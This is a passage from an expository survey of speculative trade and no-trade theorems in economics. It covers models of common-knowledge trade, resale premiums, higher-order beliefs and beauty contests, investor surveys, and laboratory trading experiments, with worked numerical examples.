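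Conversely, if no trader has such a threshold, some set of priors produces common knowledge trade. For each trader, the ranges of values in different cells then overlap, so one can pick a number in the overlap and find posteriors that make it the trader's expected value in every cell. If two traders have different numbers, they trade. Galanis gives an example with four states, in which a security pays 1 in states 1 and 4 and −1 in states 2 and 3. Trader 1 learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and trader 2 learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Trader 1 always considers −1 twice as likely as 1, while trader 2 always considers 1 twice as likely as −1. Their expected values are −1/3 and 1/3 in every state, so they can trade at 0, although together they know exactly what the security will pay.

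The converse fails if the ranges only touch. Suppose the security can be worth 0 or 1 in one of the expert's cells and 1 or 2 in the other. No number is strictly above every value in the first cell and strictly below every value in the second, so the security is not threshold verifiable. But under any prior that gives every state a positive probability, her expected value is less than 1 in the first cell and more than 1 in the second. The two expected values can never be equal, so common knowledge trade is impossible.

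Galanis avoids this by assuming, for the converse, that the security pays a different amount in every state. He describes the excluded case as an uninteresting one in which every trader's ranges share the same single number. The example does not fit that description, because an investor with no information could have any expected value between 0 and 2. The assumption is also restrictive because a state describes the traders' beliefs as well as the security's payoff, so many states usually share a payoff. States 1 and 4 do so in both the five-state market and Galanis's own four-state example. A better condition is that the expert's expected value can be the same in every cell only if a single number lies strictly between the lowest and highest values in each cell where the value varies and equals the value in every other cell.

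A more important limitation is that common knowledge trade is only one kind of trade. Suppose the expert thinks a well with oil is five times as likely to be worth 4 as 10, so she values it at 5 if she has found oil. The investor gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to values of 0, 4 and 10, so he values the well at 7.2. At a price of 6, the expert wants to sell whether or not she has found oil, so her offer reveals nothing, and the investor wants to buy. It is common knowledge that both expect to gain in every state, but the size of the expert's expected gain is not common knowledge, because it is 6 if the well is dry and 1 if it has oil.

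Galanis notes that Samet's definition of trade is weaker than his own in this way. The difference matters for his applications, which include insider trading and oracles, the services that report real-world events to a blockchain and may trade on what they know. If an insider always knows a security's exact value, nobody should trade it with them, because the insider gains only when the other person loses. But an insider who knows only whether the value is above some threshold may still find willing buyers.

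Conversation can also make common knowledge trade possible. Galanis adds a fifth state to his four-state example. In that state, the security pays 5 and trader 1 knows it. At first, trader 1's expected value differs between states, so it is not common knowledge. But if trader 1 announces an expected value other than 5, trader 2 can rule out the fifth state. That leaves the original four states, where the traders disagree by 2/3 however long they talk.

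### Which way the trade goes

In *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, Gagnon-Bartsch examines how private information affects traders who agree to disagree, and finds that the direction of trade depends on their disagreement and not on who has private information.

For example, a good report raised the earlier optimist's probability of a sale from 0.6 to 0.82 and the pessimist's from 0.4 to 0.67. Suppose that a bad report was also possible and would have lowered these probabilities to 0.33 and 0.18. Suppose also that both traders are now risk-neutral and have not yet traded. The table shows when they can trade a claim that pays 1 if the product sells.

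| Who reads the report | When they can trade | Prices at which both expect to gain |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | always | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| only the optimist | after a good report | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| only the pessimist | after a bad report | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| both | always | 0.67 to 0.82 after a good report, 0.18 to 0.33 after a bad one |

If nobody reads the report, the optimist can always buy at 0.5. If only the optimist reads it, this trade fails. The optimist would buy at 0.5 only after a good report, so the pessimist infers that the report was good, raises their estimate to 0.67 and refuses to sell. After a bad report, the two cannot trade at any price. The optimist would buy only below 0.33, but at such a price the optimist would buy after either report, so the pessimist would learn nothing from the offer, still value the claim at 0.4 and refuse to sell.

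The optimist buys in every row. Giving the report to the pessimist instead changes when the traders can trade and at what price, but not who buys. An optimist who has read a bad report can never sell the claim to the pessimist, because the pessimist would infer the bad news from the offer and value the claim at 0.18. Private information therefore impedes trade here much as it does with a common prior. Gagnon-Bartsch concludes that different priors cannot explain why people buy on good private news and sell on bad. A better explanation may be that they fail to consider what the other side knows.

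### How much money the informed traders have

In a large market, traders do not know who is on the other side of a trade. *Trade with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Ben-Porath, 2007) describes the prices that are possible when many small traders may have any priors. They trade claims that each pay a dollar in one state, they cannot borrow, and they must hold enough money to pay what they might owe.

In Ben-Porath's simplest example there are two states and every trader has a dollar. Suppose 30 per cent of the traders know the state, the rest know nothing, and the true state is 1. The informed traders spend all their money on claims on state 1. If such a claim cost less than 30 cents, the payments due to them would exceed all the money in the market, so the price must be at least 30 cents. More generally, the price of a claim on any event must be at least the share of the market's money held by traders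 who know that the event has occurred. He proves that any prices that meet this condition and allow no arbitrage are possible for some set of beliefs. The traders' attitudes to risk do not affect the range of possible prices, as long as they prefer more money to less.

The range is smaller if the traders' rationality, the balance of supply and demand, and the facts about the market are all common knowledge. Suppose a claim on state 1 costs 80 cents, so a claim on state 2 costs 20 cents. If the true state were 2, the informed traders would have pushed the price of a claim on state 2 to at least 30 cents. Every trader can therefore conclude that the state is 1, so nobody wants a claim on state 2, and the price of a claim on state 1 rises to a dollar. Unless the price reveals the state completely, it must be between 30 and 70 cents. If informed traders hold more than half the money, the price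 always reveals the state, whatever the traders' priors.

When two groups have different partial information, the group with more money can reveal its information to the other. For example, one group may know whether the state is 1, while the other knows whether it is 3. If the first group has more than half the money, the second group always learns the true state, but the first may still not be able to tell state 2 from state 3.

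Ben-Porath's traders can speculate even though their rationality is common knowledge. This is compatible with the 1990 theorem because they start with only money and have not yet bet on their different opinions. The two-state example also shows why an informed trader does not always stop trade. Some traders know exactly what each claim will pay, but the uninformed still trade because they can bet with each other as well as with the informed.

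However, such trade depends on the uninformed not knowing one another's opinions. Suppose the price is 50 cents in state 1, so that half the money backs state 1, with 30 per cent of the total from informed traders and 20 per cent from uninformed ones. If the state were 2 and the uninformed traders had the same opinions as before, only 20 per cent would back state 1, and the price could not be 50 cents. An uninformed trader who knew the others' opinions could therefore work out the state from the price. The state can stay hidden only if traders think the others' opinions might be different from what they are.

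## Traders who agree about an asset and disagree about each other

Ben-Porath's uninformed traders could keep betting only because they were unsure of one another's opinions. Traders can also bet on what others' opinions will be. In the next example, two people agree about what an asset will pay but still trade it because they disagree about what a third person will think of it tomorrow.

The asset pays 1 or nothing next year. Ann and Carl give each outcome a probability of one half, so both think the asset is worth 0.5. Carl owns a unit. Both will need cash tomorrow, so whoever owns the unit then has to sell it to Bob, the only buyer. Bob will pay 0.8 if he is optimistic and 0.2 if he is not, and Ann and Carl agree that his mood is independent of the payoff. Ann puts the chance that he is optimistic at 0.7, and Carl puts it at 0.4.

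Ann therefore expects to resell the unit for 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, while Carl expects to get only 0.44. If Carl sells to Ann today at 0.53, each expects to be 0.09 better off, even though both think the asset is worth less than 0.53.

| Bob's mood | Bob pays | Ann gains | Carl gains, compared with waiting | Ann's probability | Carl's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimistic | 0.8 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
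| not optimistic | 0.2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The need for cash affects the price but doesn't cause the trade. If whoever held the asset could keep it when Bob offered only 0.2, it would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 to Ann and 0.62 to Carl, and they could trade at any price in between.

The sale is an agreeable bet on Bob's mood, so Ann and Carl cannot have a common prior. If they had one, and no private news about Bob, they would give his optimism the same probability *p* and expect the same resale price, 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Private news would not lead to a sale either. If Ann offered to buy because she had heard that Bob was optimistic, Carl would infer this from her offer and raise his own estimate, as the traders in the five-state market did.

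A common prior between Ann and Carl would stop the trade but not necessarily bring the price down to 0.5. If both gave Bob's optimism a probability of 0.7, each would value the unit at 0.62 today, and neither would gain by trading with the other. A price of 0.5 would be guaranteed only if Bob shared the prior too. His optimism would then be a response to real news, and the asset would be worth 0.8 on average whenever he offered 0.8. The probability of optimism would have to be one half for 0.8 and 0.2 to average to 0.5, so the expected resale price would also be 0.5.

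### Bets on the payoff alone

Suppose Ann and Carl could sign contracts only on the final payoff. If a contract pays Ann *x* when the asset pays 1 and costs her *y* when it pays nothing, her expected gain is (*x* − *y*)/2 and Carl's is (*y* − *x*)/2. They cannot both expect to gain, so they do not trade.

Morris proves a general version of this in the 2020 note that restates his theorem about common priors. An outsider with no private information trades with any number of traders. What each trader receives may depend on the asset's payoff and on that trader's own type, but not on anyone else's. A trader can then judge a bet without beliefs about the other traders, so two types that assign the same probabilities to the asset's payoffs accept the same bets.

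The unrestricted theorem requires a set of weights that fits every trader's beliefs in every full state, including the types of all the others. Under the restriction, the weights have to fit only after one adds up over the other traders' types. For every trader, type and payoff, there must be a positive weight λ such that

λ(type) × (that type's probability for the payoff) = the outsider's probability for that type and payoff together.

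Morris calls this Θ-consistency, where Θ is the set of possible payoffs, and proves that it holds exactly when no acceptable bet of the restricted kind exists. Θ-consistency means that the outsider must regard each trader's forecasts as well calibrated. For example, the outsider must expect a payoff to occur on 80 per cent of the occasions when a trader gives it a probability of 0.8.

Ann, Carl and Bob can pass this test. Suppose an outsider thinks that Bob is a good judge of the asset and that he is optimistic with probability one half.

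| Bob's mood | Asset pays 1 | Asset pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| optimistic | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| not optimistic | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Bob's forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 match the two rows, and Ann and Carl's constant forecast of one half matches the column totals. The traders' beliefs are therefore Θ-consistent, although Ann and Carl disagree about how often Bob is optimistic, and both disagree with the outsider about whether his optimism is informative about the payoff. No bet on the payoff alone is acceptable to the group, but the sale at 0.53 still is, because the amount Ann receives tomorrow depends on Bob's type. Resale lets traders bet on each other's opinions without a contract that mentions those opinions.

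### Disagreement about dividends

The best-known model of resale, by Michael Harrison and David Kreps (1978), instead assumes that traders disagree about the asset itself. Harrison and Kreps defined speculation as paying more for an asset than one would if one could never resell it. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, explain the model with two groups of risk-neutral traders who disagree about the probabilities of future dividends. Nobody can sell short. At each date, the group with the higher expectation of the next dividend plus the next price buys the asset, and competition within the group raises the price to that expectation. If the other group might value the dividends more highly at some later date, today's price is higher than either group's own valuation.

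Suppose Ann and Carl both value an asset at 0.5, and a public report tomorrow is equally likely to be good or bad. Ann trusts the report, so a good one would raise her valuation to 0.8 and a bad one would lower it to 0.2. Carl thinks the report is uninformative, so his valuation will stay at 0.5. Tomorrow's price will be the higher of the two valuations, which is 0.8 after a good report and 0.5 after a bad one. Today's price is therefore 0.65.

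In this case Ann and Carl know each other's opinions and predict each other's behaviour correctly, but they disagree about the asset. The price also depends on the ban on short sales. Without the ban, Carl would sell short without limit at 0.8 an asset he thinks is worth 0.5. The bet on Bob's mood needs no ban, because someone is willing to take each side.

Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, studies how learning affects this resale premium. In his model, an asset pays a dollar or nothing each period, with a fixed probability of paying. Traders don't know this probability at first, but they all see the same dividend record, so their beliefs about it converge on the truth.

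Two of Morris's traders have no data and use different standard ways of expressing ignorance. After *s* dividends in *t* periods, the first estimates the probability of the next dividend as (*s* + 1)/(*t* + 2) and the second as (*s* + ½)/(*t* + 1). Both start at one half, but the second responds more strongly to data. After one dividend, the first trader's estimate is 2/3 and the second's is 3/4. If the first period brings no dividend, the estimates are 1/3 and 1/4. Either way, one trader will be more optimistic than the other. On a scale where each initially thinks the dividends are worth 0.5, a single resale after the first period, at the higher of the two estimates, is worth (3/4 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.54. He calculated the full price on a computer, and at an interest rate of 5 per cent it is also 0.54, a premium of 8 per cent.

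The premium shrinks towards zero as the record grows. It is also smaller when interest rates are high, because future resale is then worth less today. It stays above zero unless one trader is an optimist, meaning that their valuation is the highest after every possible record. Each of these two traders makes estimates as if they had already seen some imaginary dividends and failures. The first starts with one of each and the second with half of each. An optimist must start with at least as many imaginary dividends as anyone else and no more imaginary failures, so neither trader is an optimist.

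A trader who starts with a more favourable opinion of an asset may not keep it. Suppose one trader thinks the probability of a dividend in each period is equally likely to be 1/5 or 4/5, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 1/5 or 3/5. The first trader's initial estimate is higher, at 0.5 against 0.4. After three dividends in six periods, the first trader's estimate is still 0.5, but the second's has risen to about 0.51, because dividends in half the periods fit 3/5 much better than 1/5.

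Morris used the model to explain why newly issued shares tend to do badly after they start trading. In 1977 Edward Miller had suggested that the price of a new issue reflects the few investors who think most highly of it, and that it falls as uncertainty about the firm declines. Morris's traders can agree about the firm's value on the first day, as long as they would respond differently to later news. In a 1991 study that Morris cites, Jay Ritter found that new issues returned 17 per cent less than the market on average over their first three years. The shortfall was 34 per cent for firms less than a year old and 4 per cent for firms more than 20 years old. This fits the idea that a longer record leaves less to disagree about, though a firm's age could matter for other reasons, such as how easily people can borrow its shares. Palm was also a new issue, and some of its buyers may have been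 counting on resale.

The two traders' priors differ, so Morris has to defend dropping the common prior. He argues that there is no agreed way to choose a prior in ignorance, and that each trader would have to infer from the other's different prior that the other knew something, which is implausible if a new firm is truly new. He also accepts that the premium depends on assuming that traders cannot sell short but never run out of cash to buy with. If many investors wanted to buy more than they could afford, prices need not be too high.

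### Right about the asset and wrong about each other

Han and Kyle (2018), in *Speculative Equilibrium with Differences in Higher-Order Beliefs*, study investors who are mistaken about each other's beliefs. They start from a standard model in which investors have different information and learn from the price, then add fixed beliefs about the asset's average value, about other investors' beliefs about that value, and so on. Even if every investor's own expectation is unbiased, the asset is overvalued when each investor believes they are more optimistic than the average. They can't all be more optimistic than the average, so they have no common prior. Modest differences in these higher-order beliefs can have large effects on prices, and the effects grow without limit as the market's liquidity disappears.

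A simpler calculation than Han and Kyle's shows how a small error can grow. Suppose an asset is worth 50 on average, and every trader correctly starts with an estimate of 50 but wrongly believes that all the others start with 49. Each trader receives some private news and adjusts their estimate by 0.1 for each unit of it, and by 0.4 for each unit of everyone's average news, which they infer from the price. The price equals the traders' average estimate. Suppose the news is neutral on average, so the price would be 50 if nobody were mistaken.

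At a price of 50, each trader thinks the others started from 49 and would pay 50 only if their news had been good. A unit of average news should move the price by 0.5, so each trader infers average news of +2 and raises their own estimate by 0.8. This pushes the price to 50.8, from which they infer even better news. The price settles at 54, where each trader infers average news of (54 − 49)/0.5 = 10 and has an estimate of 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 54. The price has risen by 4 because each trader was wrong by 1 about the others' starting estimates.

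The effect equals the error times 0.4/0.1, the weight traders put on the news in the price divided by the weight they put on their own. They give some weight to their own news because random orders make the price an imperfect guide. With fewer random orders, the price is more informative and traders rely on it more. If the weights are 0.48 and 0.02, the same error of 1 raises the price by 24. This is probably why Han and Kyle's effect has no limit, since random orders are a usual source of liquidity in such models.

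Unlike Ann, who knew that she was paying 0.53 for an asset worth 0.5, the traders in this calculation think the asset is worth what they pay. They misread the price because they are mistaken about the other traders.

### Beliefs about beliefs with a common prior

John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that the other readers choose. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, show that prices can depend in this way on traders' guesses about each other, even if the traders have a common prior and make no mistakes.

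In one model, an asset pays a fixed but unknown amount after the last trading date. A new generation of traders arrives at each date, buys the asset, and sells it to the next generation. Each trader knows the public forecast, past prices, and a private signal. Traders are risk-averse and the supply of the asset varies at random, so prices do not fully reveal the private signals. Traders at the last date care about the final payoff, while earlier traders care only about the next price. The price at each date is therefore the average expectation of the next date's average expectation, and so on up to the payoff, apart from an adjustment for random supply.

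A person's forecast of their own later forecast equals their present forecast, but this is not generally true of average forecasts among people with different information. Suppose the public forecast is 50, the asset will actually pay 60, and traders' private signals are correct on average and as precise as the public forecast. The average trader then expects a payoff of 55. To guess the average opinion, a trader who expects 55 reasons that everyone else has also seen the public forecast of 50, and that their signals are centred on the true payoff, which the trader estimates at 55. The trader's guess is therefore halfway between 50 and 55, at 52.5. The average guess about other traders' guesses is 51.25. Each further level is closer to the public forecast, because that is the only information everyone is known to have.

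With three trading dates, and traders so risk-averse that prices carry almost no information, the average price follows this sequence.

| Trading date | Average opinion of the payoff | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 51.25 |
| 2 | 55 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 55 | 55 |

In less extreme cases traders learn something from prices, and the average price lies between this path and the path of average opinion. Allen and colleagues prove that until the last date the average price is further from the true payoff than average opinion is. The average price approaches that payoff slowly, which would look like momentum in returns data.

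An early trader who expects a payoff of 55 would like to buy at 51.25 and wait, but must sell before the payoff arrives. If the same traders stay in the market for two dates and the supply is very noisy, the average price equals average opinion at both dates. The effect therefore depends on how long traders can hold their positions. Allen and colleagues reply that it only requires some traders to want to spend money before the asset has made all its payments.

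The common prior limits the effect of higher-order beliefs here. Whatever the distribution of signals, repeatedly averaging traders' expectations leads to the expectation based on public information alone. The price therefore cannot move far from both the public forecast and the private signals, whereas in Han and Kyle's model it does. Trade happens because old traders sell to young ones and the supply changes, not because traders disagree about each other.

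Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2023), in *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability*, find that this kind of short-term speculation can also dampen price fluctuations when traders lack a common prior, contrary to the usual view that it makes prices more volatile. Their traders agree to disagree about how precise each other's information is, and trade partly on the disagreements they foresee. This trading also produces momentum. Whether beliefs about others push prices too far or hold them back therefore depends on what those beliefs are, which is an empirical question.

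### What investors say about each other

The longest record comes from surveys that the economist Robert Shiller began in 1989. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan (2025), in *Speculating on Higher-Order Beliefs*, use more than 20 years of these surveys to study nonfundamental speculation. This is their term for taking a position in the stock market that conflicts with one's own valuation of it, as Ann does when she buys at 0.53.

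The figures in their 2024 working paper cover July 2001 to April 2023. Each month a survey firm mailed questionnaires to 500 wealthy individuals and 500 institutional investors in the United States, aiming for 20 to 50 replies from each group. This produced 6,688 replies from individuals and 5,591 from institutions.

| Response | Individuals | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| many people are very optimistic about stocks, and I must be careful not to be influenced | 59% | 52% |
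| many people are very pessimistic about stocks, and I must be careful not to be influenced | 62% | 62% |
| I expect an eventual fall but advise holding a lot of stocks for now | 35% | 33% |
| I expect an eventual rise but advise holding fewer stocks for now | 35% | 32% |

Only about 7 or 8 per cent agreed with both of the last two statements. Around six in ten respondents in each group therefore recommended a position that went against their own long-term view.

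Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan combine the first two answers into a score, which is high when a respondent thinks others are too optimistic. In months when the average score was high, respondents tended to call the market overvalued, with a correlation of 0.59. A score one point higher went with an expected return about 1.6 percentage points higher over the next month and about 2.1 points lower over the next year. Respondents with high scores seem to expect others to become even more optimistic before prices fall. Good economic news raised both the score and the expected return for the next month.

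The pattern is much weaker when one compares people within the same month, as one must with Ann and Carl. Respondents who thought others were too optimistic expected lower returns over the next year than the rest did, but about the same return over the next month. The monthly averages could therefore be moving together because everyone reacts to the same news. But someone who thinks others are too optimistic today may not expect them to be more so next month, and the survey did not ask about that directly.

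Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan also compare the answers with positions in futures, contracts to buy or sell later at a price fixed now. In quarterly data, funds' net position in Dow Jones index futures had a correlation of 0.40 with respondents' expectations for the next month and 0.02 with their expectations for the next year. This suggests that investors act on their short-term views. A strategy that followed the average one-month forecast earned less than the safe interest rate on average. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility, was −0.29.

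To explain these results, the working paper describes speculators who underestimate other traders. They think the others trade only on fundamentals and expect good times to last too long, so the speculators expect large overvaluation after good news. When the price rises less than that, they conclude that the others have heard only part of the news, and they buy because they expect the others to catch up soon. As in Han and Kyle's model, traders misread the price because they have wrong beliefs about other traders. If the speculators do more rounds of reasoning, the effect on prices shrinks and eventually disappears.

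Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024), in *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, tried to find out how people's beliefs about others affect what they do. In November 2023 they asked 3,372 working Americans who invested in the stock market what return they expected from the S&P 500 and what return they thought other investors expected. The average answers were close, at 3.36 and 3.81 per cent, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.51.

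Gorodnichenko and Yin then told some randomly chosen respondents that company earnings had grown by only 2 per cent over the past year, and others that investors in the survey expected a return of 3.21 per cent on average. The earnings figure lowered both respondents' own expectations and their estimates of other people's expectations by about one percentage point. The survey figure lowered their estimates of other people's expectations by 1.4 points but hardly changed their own expectations. Because the two facts affected the two beliefs differently, Gorodnichenko and Yin could estimate the effect of each belief separately.

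In February 2024, 2,151 respondents reported their holdings. Each additional percentage point in a person's own expected return raised the share of their wealth in risky assets by about 1.5 points, while each additional point in the return they thought others expected lowered it by about 1.4 points. Ann, by contrast, buys because she thinks Bob will be optimistic. Gorodnichenko and Yin explain the difference by how quickly people expect to react. Ann expects to sell to Bob after his optimism has raised the price, but only 22.5 per cent of respondents thought they reacted to news faster than other investors. Someone who expects to react late may think others' optimism will already have raised the price, and so expect a disappointing return.

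These estimates have weaknesses. The effects on beliefs had disappeared by February, when Gorodnichenko and Yin measured the holdings. The estimate for each belief is much smaller and statistically insignificant unless both beliefs are included. The results may also differ from Shiller's because his respondents were institutions and rich individuals, who may expect to be faster than the average investor.

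### What the surveys cannot separate

An investor who thinks others are too optimistic might have a different prior or just different information. In Allen and colleagues' example, a trader with a private signal of 40 expects the asset to pay 45 and expects average opinion to be 47.5. In a survey, this trader would say that others are too optimistic, and a trader with a signal of 60 would say that they are too pessimistic, even though both have the same prior as everyone else. So even if most investors think others are wrong, that is not evidence against a common prior unless we also know what information each investor had.

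Two predictions of the same example do not fit Gorodnichenko and Yin's data. If private signals about the payoff were the only source of disagreement, a person's estimate of others' opinions would follow exactly from their own opinion, so the correlation between the two would be 1. Estimates of others' opinions would also vary less from person to person than opinions of the payoff. In the survey, the correlation was only 0.51, and the standard deviations were 5.61 points for people's own expectations and 5.62 for what they thought others expected. Like Ann and Carl, some people may hold views of other investors that do not come from their view of the market. They may equally have answered an unfamiliar question carelessly, which would also lower the correlation and increase the spread.

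The wording of Shiller's questions adds to the uncertainty. Each statement combines a claim about other people with a warning to oneself, and many respondents agreed both that others were very optimistic and that others were very pessimistic. Expected returns are also hard to interpret, because a forecast of next month's price combines the respondent's views on the economy, on other investors' opinions, and on what those investors think of each other. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan cannot match respondents to their trades, so the people who called the market overvalued may not be the ones who bought.

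An experiment that tells people what others expect has a similar difficulty, because respondents may treat other investors' forecasts as evidence about the payoff as well as about those investors. Neither survey measures what investors think others believe about others. Asking about more levels of belief would help to show which model of prices is closest to the truth, but Lipman's result implies that even perfect answers at any finite number of levels could not establish that the respondents share a prior.

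## Bets in the laboratory and small doubts about the other trader

Unlike survey researchers, experimenters can control what their subjects know. In the experiments below, a computer draws the state and the private signals, and the subjects learn beforehand which probabilities it uses, so they share a common prior if they believe the instructions. Many subjects trade in these games, although rational subjects should never do so.

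### An asset whose value depends on two numbers

Carrillo and Palfrey (2007), in *No Trade*, had 86 Princeton students each play 20 rounds, with a new partner every time. In each round the seller owned an asset, and each player saw a new private number that the computer drew at random from 0 to 100. Depending on the session, the asset was worth the average of the two numbers, the smaller one or the larger one. In some sessions the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused. In the others, which Carrillo and Palfrey call auctions, both wrote down a price at the same time, and they traded at the seller's price if the buyer's was at least as high.

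Milgrom and Stokey's theorem doesn't cover this game, because a seller who is more risk-averse than the buyer might want to sell for that reason alone. Carrillo and Palfrey therefore prove separately that rational players never trade. Suppose some sellers would ask 50 and some buyers would accept. Consider the seller with the highest number among those sellers and the buyer with the lowest number among those buyers.

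- The buyer can gain only if the asset is worth more than 50 when paired with at least one of these sellers. It must then be worth more than 50 when paired with the highest.
- The seller can gain only if the asset is worth less than 50 when paired with at least one of these buyers. It must then be worth less than 50 when paired with the lowest.

The asset cannot be worth both more and less than 50 when these two people meet, so one of them should refuse. The same argument then applies to whoever is left.

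| Asset is worth | Trading method | Rounds with a trade | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Seller's average gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average number | seller's price | 31.9% | 33.1% | 30.8% | −4.6 |
| average number | auction | 26.7% | 31.7% | 21.7% | −4.2 |
| smaller number | seller's price | 24.2% | 28.3% | 20.0% | −5.4 |
| smaller number | auction | 16.7% | 15.0% | 18.3% | 7.7 |
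| larger number | seller's price | 30.8% | 36.7% | 25.0% | −7.8 |
| larger number | auction | 21.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | −12.8 |

In about half of the rounds the buyer had the lower number, and even careless players then had little reason to trade. When the buyer had the higher number, the players traded between 32 and 58 per cent of the time. Carrillo and Palfrey's *No trade*, in the version published in 2011, reports trade in 19 to 35 per cent of all rounds.

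Experience made little difference. Trade became rarer in four treatments and more common in two, although subjects played both roles and saw the other player's number after every round. Sellers kept losing money even though a safe pricing rule was available. If the asset is worth the average of the two players' numbers, a seller who asks for 50 plus half of their own number can never lose, and enough buyers accepted such prices to make the rule profitable.

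### Who should refuse first

The version in which the asset is worth the larger number shows how far subjects reasoned. Suppose the price is 60.

1. A seller whose number is above 60 should not sell, because the asset is worth at least that number.
2. A buyer who has worked this out knows that the seller's number is at most 60. If the buyer's own number is below 60, the asset is worth no more than 60, so the buyer should refuse.
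3. A seller who has worked this out knows that only buyers with numbers of 60 or more will accept. The asset is then worth at least 60, so no seller should ask 60.

The same steps rule out every price below 100, so all sellers should ask 100.

Most sellers seem to have taken the first step. A line fitted to their prices gives about 60 for a seller whose number is zero, and it stays above the seller's number until that number reaches 94. Many buyers missed the second step. In 27 per cent of sales where the seller set the price, the buyer's number was no higher than the price, and by Carrillo and Palfrey's estimate a typical buyer with a number of 40 would accept any price up to about 62. Few sellers took the third step, since only 8 per cent of their prices were 100.

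Carrillo and Palfrey mention an earlier game by Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat that is closer to Milgrom and Stokey's bet. One player's gain is always the other's loss, and the bet counts only if both accept. Subjects often bet in this game too. Erev and colleagues report in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* that people also accept many bets in games where the two players together lose money.

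### A swap that costs two dollars

Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, simplified the decision further to find out why people trade. A computer picks red or blue with equal probability. One subject owns a red asset and the other a blue one. The asset of the chosen colour is worth $10 and the other $2. Each subject receives a private clue to the colour that is right 70 per cent of the time. If both agree to trade, they swap assets and pay $2 each.

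Suppose Ann owns the red asset and her clue is blue. If she considers only her clue, she expects to gain 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 − 2 = $1.20 from a swap. But if Bob follows his own clue, he agrees only when it is red. The two clues then cancel out, so each colour is equally likely and Ann expects to lose the $2 fee. A dislike of risk can't explain a swap, because both assets are equally risky.

Magnani and Oprea recruited 250 people online. The subjects decided in advance what to do after each clue and received no feedback. When their clue favoured the other asset, 66 per cent agreed to swap.

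The subjects also decided whether to swap for each possible pair of clues, with the other person's clue on the screen. When Ann's clue was blue and Bob's was red, which is the pair she should infer from his acceptance, only 32 per cent agreed to swap. When the clues were reversed, so that her own was a reason to keep the asset and his was a reason for her to swap, 18 per cent agreed. The two pairs contain the same information, so the difference measures how much extra weight people give to their own clue.

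Subjects who answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt traded at least as often as the others, so the subjects' mistakes did not come from misunderstanding the rules. Those who scored well on a reasoning test were slightly more likely to trade than the rest.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | How the trader decides | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neglect of what acceptance reveals | uses only their own signal | trade falls when the other's signal becomes visible |
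| limited steps of reasoning | reacts to a counterpart who reasons one step less | trade falls quickly with each extra step |
| random error | sometimes accepts a trade that looks bad | some people trade against their own signal |
| doubt about the other's rationality | suspects that the other accepts for no good reason | people with a low opinion of others trade more |

The evidence most strongly supports the explanation that traders neglect what others' actions reveal. In Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's theory of "cursed equilibrium", every trader does this. A buyer who ignores the seller's reasons for selling, and whose own number is *b*, values the average-number asset at 25 + 0.5*b*. This is close to 22.8 + 0.55*b*, the line that best separates the prices buyers accepted from those they refused. Magnani and Oprea's results also support neglect, because the share of subjects who agreed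 to swap halved once they could see what they had failed to infer. They estimate that between 33 and 54 per cent of subjects neglected what the other trader's acceptance revealed.

Two results do not fit the cursed model, though. It predicts that sellers lose money only in the version where the asset is worth the larger number, but sellers who named a price lost money on average in all three versions. It also predicts the least trade in the larger-number version, which had almost the most.

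To see what limited reasoning predicts, suppose the asset is worth the average of the two traders' numbers and the price is fixed at 50. Traders who ignore each other's reasons sell if their number is below 50 and buy if it is above 50, so they trade in a quarter of all cases. If sellers realise that buyers have numbers above 50, or 75 on average, they should sell only below 25. Buyers who reason the same way should buy only above 75, so trade falls to one case in 16. With another step, the cut-offs become 12.5 and 87.5, and trade falls to one case in 64. Carrillo and Palfrey's subjects set their own prices, but they traded in 27 to 32 per cent of the rounds, which suggests that few took even one step. Limited reasoning cannot fully explain such behaviour, because Erev and colleagues observed frequent betting even in games where it predicts none.

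Subjects did make random errors. In each of the three situations where a subject's own clue favoured keeping the asset, between 10 and 20 per cent still agreed to swap, and a third of subjects did so at least once. But in Magnani and Oprea's model of error, a person who expects a loss accepts less than half the time. Error alone could therefore produce a 66 per cent acceptance rate only if other people's errors made swapping profitable, and they did not.

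Magnani and Oprea tested whether subjects neglect the other trader's clue because they doubt that trader's reasoning. They asked subjects to predict how many of six reasoning puzzles another participant would solve. The quarter with the highest predictions were as likely as everyone else to neglect the clue. This is evidence against doubt as the explanation, although someone may think a stranger is good at puzzles and still expect them to trade carelessly.

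The experiment also tested overconfidence. *Why do people violate no-trade theorems?* (Magnani 2023) had listed this as a leading explanation, along with neglect and attachment to one's own signal. In a second set of tasks, the accuracy of a clue increased from 50 to 92 per cent with the number of puzzles its owner solved. When the screen showed contradictory clues, the share of subjects who swapped rose from 32 to 50 per cent. Forty per cent of subjects expected to beat their partner and 22 per cent expected to lose, but those who expected to win were no more likely to give their own clue extra weight. Magnani and Oprea conclude that people pay more attention to a clue when it depends on their own skill.

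In *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014) recorded which payoffs subjects looked at on screen during games with three information states. Subjects often failed to look at payoffs they needed to work out the best choice, and higher stakes did not change this. An earlier version, *Measuring Attention and Strategic Behavior in Games with Private Information*, reports that subjects moved only modestly towards equilibrium over 40 rounds, and finds little support for either random error or the cursed model.

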